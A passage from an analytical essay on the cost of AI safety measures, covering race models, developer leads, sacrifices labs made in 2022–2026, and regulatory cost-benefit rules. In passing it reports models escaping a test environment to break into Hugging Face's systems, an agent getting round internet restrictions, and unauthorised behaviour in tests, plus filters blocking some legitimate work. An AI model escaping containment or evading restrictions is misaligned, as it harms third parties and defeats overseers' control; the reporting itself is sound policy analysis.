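| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally increase the danger, but adding a team can reduce it when enmity is low. If enmity (e) is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions while staying ahead.

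More surprisingly, the race is safer when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up, and stronger teams will cut theirs in response. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that knowledge of capabilities increases the risk, but the table shows that this is true only when teams go from no information to some. When e is 0.5, making every capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

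In the public case, the largest tax a leader can sustain is its advantage divided by e, so competition allows a larger tax when rivals fear each other's success less. If e is 1, the leader gives up exactly its advantage for safety, which is the most that Hubinger's standard would allow. If e is 0.5, it can give up twice its advantage. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while its rival chooses 0.3. The two are then level, and the rival could win by cutting its safety very slightly. But winning at a safety level of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to the rival, and losing to a leader whose safety is 0.6 is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by cutting further.

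Later models have qualified these results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) finds that when capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may race more dangerously. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy strategies that have worked for others. If one of them could soon dominate the field, those who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation may be necessary. If dominance is a long way off, it is better under some conditions to encourage risk, because the benefits of faster progress outweigh the danger.

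The original model also leaves out much that matters for a legible design. It has one race and one winner, so it cannot represent customers who choose between products every year. It lets teams adjust safety by any amount, but a real developer has to decide before training starts whether to build a legible world model. And nobody in the model can spend money to reduce the safety tax.

### How far ahead developers are

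Leads among American companies are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 estimate that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are upper limits, so typical leads are smaller. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were also close on Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, when the two points between them amounted to less than two months of progress. Leads can temporarily be longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei described Anthropic's lead with Mythos, which it held back for four months, as "several" months.

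Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models range from six to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk cites an average gap of seven months, which Epoch AI calculated from public release dates, and suggests adding two more because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

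The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese models were not far behind in intelligence. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The institute calculates from past trends that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The lag formula with fifteenfold growth gives 12. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole recovers slightly more, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all.

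These figures imply a limit on k. A 16-fold compute advantage would allow a k of up to 16, but if distillation removes half the lead, the remaining advantage is the square root of 16, or 4. A legible design with a k of 10 would then leave an American developer behind its Chinese rivals, though it might stay ahead if American companies could stop the distillation. Anthropic says that its recent safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to hide the code it writes or the actions it takes, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have learned most from American models in coding. Export controls could widen the gap, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres.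 China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths.

Catching up with a leader is also easier than overtaking one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He thinks it is larger than Amodei believes, especially if the worry is that China would advance the frontier on its own. If he is right, using up the whole lead would let China catch up but not necessarily overtake. The rule that t must be less than l would then be too strict for competition between the two countries, though it could still be right for two American companies that do their own frontier research.

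### How much time there might be for safety

The time available depends on politics as well as technical leads. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what to do under different amounts of political will. The table adds the largest multiplier that would fit into each period if a developer spent the whole period on a legible design. It assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold each year under Plans B and C, but only doubles each year under Plan A because that plan deliberately slows development.

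| Plan | Who provides the time | Time available | Largest k that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | About 1,000 |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 15 to 3,400 |
| C | A leading company, from its own lead | 2–9 months | 1.6 to 7.6 |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company gets limited compute | Little or none | Close to 1 |

Gao and colleagues' estimate implies a delay of 20 to 31 months, which would fit within Plan A or the longer versions of Plan B, but not Plan C. Under Plan D, the team could not train a legible version of the company's main model. It might still be able to train a small legible model to check a few important outputs, since the company would not have to wait for it.

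A developer under Plan C also has to decide when to use its lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* advises accepting some risk of losing control in the earlier stages to leave more time for making the later handoff to AI systems safe. A legible world model fits this advice poorly because the tax begins with the first training run. If the model causes a six-month delay at the start of a nine-month lead, only three months remain for the handoff. The delay is worthwhile only if legibility then saves at least six months of safety work or makes the handoff much safer than the extra time would have.

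### Which standard applies

A developer can test whether a tax would drive customers away by raising a model's price, or slowing the model down, by the same amount. If few users leave, the developer can sustain a moderate overhead. Tom's Hardware reports that many users have already moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For AI sold to the general public, a developer's lead is therefore weak protection against a large running cost, and something close to Christiano's standard probably applies. The grid operator with a regional monopoly faces much less of this pressure.

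Hubinger's standard is more relevant if being first brings a lasting advantage. Leads that grow once companies use their own models for research would be evidence of this. If first place changes hands every few months, a company that uses its lead to work on safety loses some revenue but can probably stay in the industry. If the leader pulls further ahead with each generation, losing first place could be permanent, and companies will be much less willing to risk it. Kokotajlo hopes for a middle case, because developers need time to make systems safe, but intense competition over price and quality also takes time to drive out careful designs.

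Applying the threshold standard requires a named task, a test showing that the constrained system can do it, and a reason to think that doing it would protect people from systems that others control. The last may be the hardest to provide. ARIA's planned gatekeeper, for example, would not have protected anyone from powerful AI that other developers released openly.

Whether an agreement or law can sustain a large tax depends on whether rivals outside the rules also slow down. A real slowdown would test ChinaTalk's argument. If a six-month delay in American progress shrank the gap with China by six months, drafting would matter less than ChinaTalk thinks. If the gap barely changed, the United States could impose a larger tax on its own companies than the size of their lead suggests. A six-week delay, like the one Amodei announced, is too short to settle this, because it amounts to only about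 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, and the choice of method alone can change a measured lag by two months.

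## What frontier developers have paid for safety

Leading AI companies have already given up computing power, postponed training runs and chosen not to sell some products for the sake of safety. These sacrifices are more direct evidence of what developers will accept than any model of an AI race. The evidence still needs careful reading, because companies announce sacrifices they plan to make as readily as ones they have made, and safety is rarely their only reason.

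### Promises and costs

A developer gives something up for safety when, for instance, it spends compute on monitoring or leaves a finished model unsold. A promise only commits it to do so later. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team the same month.

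Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would soon have been much less than 20% of its compute, because the 20% was based on its compute in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of one year's total is less than 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the following year's.

Anthropic has also changed its promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes. It also promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision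 had replaced the old commitment, and that the current policy did set ability thresholds for the fourth level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Safety promises can still delay a release. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the soon-to-be-released Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company's policy provided for delaying a release in such cases. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Anthropic spent almost a week on further tests and concluded that the model was less dangerous than its staff had feared. Amodei called the delay painful. At the time, rivals were preparing their own releases and he was closing a funding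 round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

A company gives up very little just by asking the whole industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the day the company announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Amodei also asked all developers to slow down in his September 2026 essay. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access and the right to publish their findings. Those findings could embarrass the company, but admitting evaluators does not slow its research.

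### The costs on record

The table lists costs that developers had begun to bear by the end of November 2026. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves.

| Date | What the developer did | Size | Unit | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic withheld the first Claude | Probably billions | Dollars of lost business | Fear of starting a race | At least three months |
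| February 2025 | Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost 1 | Weeks before release | Warning about biological weapons | One-off |
| 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic developed filters against misuse | 23.7%, later about 1% | Extra inference compute | Dangerous requests | Whenever the filters run |
| February 2026 | Anthropic held back Mythos | About 4 | Months before release | Hacking ability | One-off |
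| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 | Weeks of training | Hugging Face incident | One-off |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run | More than 2 | Weeks of delay | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
| August 2026 | OpenAI expanded its monitoring | About 20% | Extra compute, as a share of the inference it monitors | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Continuing |
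| September 2026 | OpenAI paused work with tools on its most capable models | Not stated | Lost research time | An agent that got round internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Lost sales | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Still held back on 18 November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run | At least 6 | Weeks of delay | Security and alignment, but no particular incident | Until January or later |
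| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed the use of new models in building their successors | 14 | Days for each frontier model | AI's growing part in AI research | Continuing, as an experiment |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total because several of them overlap. For example, OpenAI's two-week pause fell within the longer hold on its largest run.

### What OpenAI gave up

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. A few weeks later, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response. The company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute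 code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

The effects lasted longer than the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't quantify either. Even so, much of its work continued. It moved safety research to the new environments first, trained smaller models under stricter controls, and launched Astra in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

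The best figure OpenAI has given is for the automated systems that monitor its models for signs of unauthorised behaviour. In August it estimated that these systems used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitored. At first the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute the monitored inference uses. If the share is a quarter, monitoring adds 5% to the company's compute use, and if it is half, 10%.

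An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the monitoring had spread to most internal and external uses of frontier models. The total cost has therefore probably risen, unless the systems have become cheaper.

Customers do lose some performance. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a company using the model through the API loses the task. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. It would need to know how many legitimate tasks the safeguards stop, and what those tasks were worth, before it could add this loss to the 20%.

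OpenAI paused again in September. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November it was still holding the model back and said its safety requirements were slowing releases.

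OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live access to the internet. This constrains training itself, so it is closer to a constrained design than a filter or a pause is. A model trained this way may be worse at using live websites, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it is.

### What Anthropic gave up

TIME wrote that Anthropic's decision to withhold the first Claude in 2022 probably cost it billions of dollars. The company had about 50 employees and a chatbot more capable than anything its CEO, Dario Amodei, had seen. He held it back for internal safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected he had made the right choice, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

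Anthropic's longest recent delay was with Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding the model back from February to June 2026. When the company released a safer version in June, its head of product management for research said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A withheld model can still be useful, however. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos to find and repair security flaws, and a developer can also use an unreleased model in its own research. Four months without general sales may therefore set a developer back by much less than four months.

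The compute overhead of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous requests and answers, has fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported an inference overhead of 23.7% for a version meant to be practical to deploy. That version also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic's redesigned version of January 2026 had an overhead of about 1%. A developer that accepts a large overhead may expect a similar fall, in which case the initial figure overstates the long-term overhead.

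Anthropic has also lost favour with a large customer by keeping its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the Trump administration wanted the company to remove some of its models' guardrails, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk when it refused.

Anthropic first disclosed in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before listing its shares, that it had delayed its next pretraining run by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's warnings that safety measures may slow its gains in capability compared with competitors and affect revenue growth. The company also said that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic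 IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports a further warning that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals. As these reports describe them, the warnings include no dollar figure for the delay.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he cited both security and alignment as reasons, said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus had already disclosed this delay, so an assessor should count it only once.

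Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If its next model arrives six weeks late and the company loses 5% (an invented figure) of its revenue during that time, the delay costs it roughly $390 million, but it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The true loss could be greater if customers leave for good, or smaller if the company uses the training chips for something else in the meantime and starts the training run with better methods.

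Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and researchers can keep using the previous model for everything else, so the rule delays research by much less than 14 days. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do as much as they could in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. With three such models a year, they lose about a week a year. The loss would grow if each new model were a larger improvement on the last, and it would be very large if research were fully automated.

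Anthropic has also put some new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new models to sell that autumn.

Outsiders can't check most of these delays. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see it start. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had reason to make the delay sound minor to investors and substantial to people worried about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so the delay is more believable because it appears there as well as in the other announcement.

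### Releases during the pauses

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra throughout that period, and Anthropic had already decided to postpone its training run. When OpenAI announced its August pause, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. That contrast may be too simple, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Neither company's release schedule shows how much it spends on safety.

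Rivals' releases make OpenAI's and Anthropic's sacrifices more informative. OpenAI paused without any agreement that the others would pause too, so it risked losing up to two weeks relative to them, whether it was ahead or behind.

Anthropic also released new products quickly when it faced competition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported on 19 September that the company was considering a new model to counter Astra, a week after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. This suggests that it was unwilling to wait long before responding to a rival's product, though that doesn't contradict a proposal to slow all frontier development.

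OpenAI has also disbanded safety teams and allegedly scaled back some of its safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. David Robinson, who led the company's work on safety transparency until he resigned in 2026, argues that it fixes problems only after they appear. He also thinks AI developers work with far less redundancy than nuclear engineers or the aviation industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, OpenAI's spending after July 2026 partly covers precautions it could have taken earlier.

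Developers have also released models before publishing any results from safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google may well have done the tests before the release, but buyers and researchers could not see the results.

### From a payment to willingness

A developer that pays voluntarily must expect the benefits to be worth the cost. Let c be the cost it expects, S the value it places on the added safety, and O the value of anything else it gains by paying. It pays only if S + O is at least c, so

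$$S \ge c - O$$

Suppose a company spends $100 million on protecting its model weights and would have spent $70 million to protect its trade secrets alone. The payment shows that it values the safety benefit at $30 million or more. If it would have spent $100 million to protect its trade secrets anyway, the payment is no evidence of how much it values safety.

Anthropic's postponed training run raises this problem. Protecting model weights makes it harder for criminals or hostile states to misuse the model, but it also keeps an expensive asset from competitors. A legible world model would not provide that second benefit, so a company might accept a six-week delay for better security but refuse the same delay for legibility. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous, because few customers want a model that does things they haven't authorised.

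Liability gives developers another reason to pay for safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about lawsuits over harm its models cause. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that it also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer, including a competitor, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A purely commercial company would therefore spend something on preventing accidents. Legibility could also reduce the risk from lawsuits if it made accidents less likely or helped a company defend its decisions in court.

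A reputation for safety also helps companies recruit. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz calls this a useful effect, but argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure may explain some of its choices.

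Share listings make motives still harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, eleven days after trading began. Investors may have welcomed the delay, in which case it cost shareholders nothing. But Tech Trenches points out that funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them, so we can't tell from the share price how much of the rise, if any, was a response to the delay.

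OpenAI's listing is just as ambiguous. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Giving up a chance to raise billions of dollars would be one of the largest costs any developer has borne for safety. However, Saini and Wang also report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that volatile markets were leading other companies to delay their listings, so OpenAI might have waited anyway.

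A developer's willingness to sacrifice for safety depends on the cost it expected when it decided, which may be very different from the final cost. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Amodei did not knowingly give up the billions that Anthropic probably lost. A developer that begins an open-ended pause doesn't know the full cost either, but it can end the pause if it becomes too expensive. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a pause should last until the developer meets a safety standard, not for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's pause looked genuine but that its length would depend on market pressure. Until such a pause ends, an assessor can count only the time the developer has already given up.

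What each developer gave up for safety also reflects the conditions at the time. OpenAI made its largest sacrifices just after its models had attacked another company. It might give up less after a quiet year, and far more after an incident that killed people. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, so it is slightly better evidence of what a developer will do in ordinary conditions. But Anthropic had a great deal of cash and strong sales when it decided to delay, and a smaller company might not be able to do the same.

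### Refusals that nobody sees

The overheads a developer has accepted for safety give a lower limit on what it would accept, and only its refusals can give an upper limit. But a developer that rejects a safe design because the overhead is too high has no reason to tell anyone. Suppose a developer considers four measures, with overheads of 5%, 20%, 60% and 300%, and adopts only the first two. Outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the 60% measure or nobody ever proposed it. A developer that would accept at most 25% could therefore publish the same list of overheads as one that would accept up to 250% but never considered the 60% measure.

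Even a developer's public refusal to pause may not show the most it would give up for safety. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was claiming that a pause would bring little benefit, so we can't infer from its answer how much it would give up if it thought the danger was greater.

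Anthropic's revised policy comes closest to stating a limit. The company will pause only if it has a significant lead, so it is applying something like Hubinger's test of training competitiveness to itself. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. Still, the postponed training run shows that it will accept a six-week delay even if no other company does the same. Leads among American companies are so short that six weeks could use up a good part of one.

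To find the upper limit, an assessor would need records of the safety measures developers considered and rejected. Embedded evaluators might be able to collect these records by asking which measures a company had estimated costs for in the past year, what the estimates were, and why it rejected the ones it did. The answers would be more useful than another announcement of a pause if the company let the evaluators publish the figures.

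### How far this is from the price of a legible model

The costs in the table are for monitoring, filters, security work and time, mostly around ordinary models, and none are for a legible architecture. The closest is OpenAI's monitoring, part of which involves reading the models' written reasoning. This gives OpenAI a practical reason to keep the reasoning readable, but the 20% covers only the monitors, not any ability OpenAI gives up to keep it that way.

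Frontier developers have accepted far smaller burdens than the one Gao and colleagues estimate for weight-sparse models. If running a weight-sparse model takes 100 times as much compute, the overhead is 9,900%, almost 500 times OpenAI's figure for monitoring. The delays were also short by comparison. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, Anthropic's six-week delay would make up for a design that needs about 1.4 times as much compute, and the four months for which it withheld Mythos would make up for one that needs about 2.5 times as much.

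These measures were also easier to reverse than spending on training a legible world model. OpenAI could restart a training run within weeks and adjust its monitoring whenever it slowed customers down too much. A developer's willingness to accept a 20% overhead on a system that already works is therefore weak evidence that it would accept even a 20% increase in training cost for a system that may not work.

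Using a legible model only in a restricted role would be much closer to what developers have been observed to spend on safety. OpenAI spends 20% as much on monitoring as on the inference it monitors. For the same amount, it could instead have a legible model with a k of 100 take over a job that uses 0.2% of that inference. That might be enough to review a small number of dangerous actions, but OpenAI would still have to train the model and find another way to monitor everything else.

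## What regulators could require

A regulator considering a safety requirement has to ask how much it would burden society as a whole and how much it would help developers whom the law doesn't reach. The regulator need not ask whether one company could bear the burden alone, because a law can impose the same requirement on every developer it covers.

A company's lost revenue isn't always a loss to society. If Anthropic releases a model late and loses $390 million in sales to OpenAI, the customers still get most of what they wanted. But if a law delays every company, customers have to wait for better models. The regulator should count what they lose by waiting, such as medical research that starts later, along with the extra computing power, staff and enforcement.

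A requirement is worth imposing if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost to society. Suppose a regulator requires a legible version of a model whose training compute would otherwise cost $50 million, the estimate Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4. With a k of 1,000, the top of Gao and colleagues' range, the extra compute costs about $50 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, the requirement breaks even when it reduces the probability by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.95%.

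That loss doesn't include the value of human lives. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3.4 quadrillion. The $50 billion then breaks even at 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 68,000.

When the loss L from a catastrophe is this large, even a very small reduction in its probability, Δp, can justify almost any cost. The regulator therefore needs evidence for Δp more than a better estimate of L. No experiment has measured how much a legible world model would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The regulator should also count only the reduction that cheaper measures would not achieve. If monitoring removes most of the danger for a hundredth of the cost, Δp is only the further reduction that the legible model adds.

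### Jones's estimate of worthwhile spending

The best-known attempt to put numbers into this kind of calculation is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones accepts that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

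His model assumes a single risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a period of T years. If a country spends a share s of its GDP on reducing the risk in each of those years, the remaining risk is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[\,1 - \varphi + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending a year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The model balances the consumption people give up against the value of a better chance of survival.

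| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
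| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the best amount can be lower because the country needs to spend less, as the row for 80% shows. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

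These percentages look too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 at his figure of $56,000 a year. The programme reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so it costs more than its benefit is worth. The problem seems to be that the equation in the March 2025 version includes only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

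Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the result as dividing the initial risk by ten. The best amount is then 15.8% for an initial risk of 10%, 8.3% for 5%, and zero for 1%. Spending on this scale may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The model also counts only benefits to the people who pay, so the case for spending is stronger if one country's spending protects everyone.

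The value of ξ is the weakest input, because there is no record of how safety spending affects extinction risk. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised an earlier version as bold but stressed the huge uncertainty about its parameters. At Jones's baseline rate, spending $50 billion in the United States would reduce the risk by only about 0.0006 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed to break even when counting only American lives. A particular rule could reduce the risk by far more or far less, so a regulator should estimate that rule's effect.

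A regulator can argue for large precautions without appealing to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to one based on future generations, partly because the latter would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democratic government could not act on it.

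### The British rule of gross disproportion

British safety law asks for more than breaking even. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and since the case of *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949 courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. With g as the factor of disproportion, the employer must act if

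$$C < g \times \Delta p \times L$$

The law sets no value for g. As a starting point, the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, has used factors of about two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The table shows the smallest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would oblige a developer to accept the $50 billion cost.

| Loss | Break-even | g = 2 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
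| $100 trillion | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| $3.4 quadrillion | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.00015 |

In Jones's model, a factor of ten cancels the division by ten, so a regulator who counted all ten years of spending but followed the British rule would again arrive at 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 1%.

But the Executive might never reach that calculation, because it generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the developer would have to reduce it at least tenfold before anyone compared costs and benefits. In Jones's baseline, even unlimited spending only halves the risk.

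The British rule also ignores whether a particular company can afford a precaution, so it could require a legible design even if that would bankrupt a small developer. The competitiveness standard, by contrast, judges a design by whether a developer with a reasonable lead could bear it.

### Drugs and aircraft

Medicine shows how expensive a testing requirement can become. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that bringing a new drug to market in the United States cost a median of $985 million, including failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years. The final trials that regulators rely on are a small part of this. Moore and colleagues put the median cost of one at $19 million in 2018. Much of the total comes from failure and delay, so the cost of a final trial is a poor guide to the cost of the whole system. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026,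 puts the typical time for a drug to pass through the American or European regulatory process at seven to eight years.

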